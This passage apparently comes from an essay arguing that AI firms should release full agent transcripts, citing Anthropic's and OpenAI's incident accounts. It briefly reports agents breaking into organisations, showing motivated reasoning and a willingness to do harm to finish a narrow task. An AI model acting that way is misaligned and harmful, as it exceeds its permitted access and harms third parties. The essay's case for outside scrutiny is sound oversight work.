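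Releasing agents' records lets people check an interpretation for themselves. On 30 July Anthropic called its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it still blamed poor operational security, but also identified two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. With the transcripts in July, outsiders could have made that case without waiting for Anthropic to revise its view. In September Anthropic published the transcript behind one of its experiments so that others could build on its analysis.

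OpenAI's August account also quoted its agents at length, but OpenAI chose the quotations. A few vivid lines can make agents look more cunning or more confused than the full record would, and nobody can tell which without reading the rest. Releasing the full transcripts is also risky, because they may contain working attacks and the victims' passwords. Anthropic said in July that it couldn't publish more of its own transcripts without endangering the organisations its models had broken into. Giving vetted researchers access to the complete records would reduce that danger, provided somebody other than the company did the vetting.
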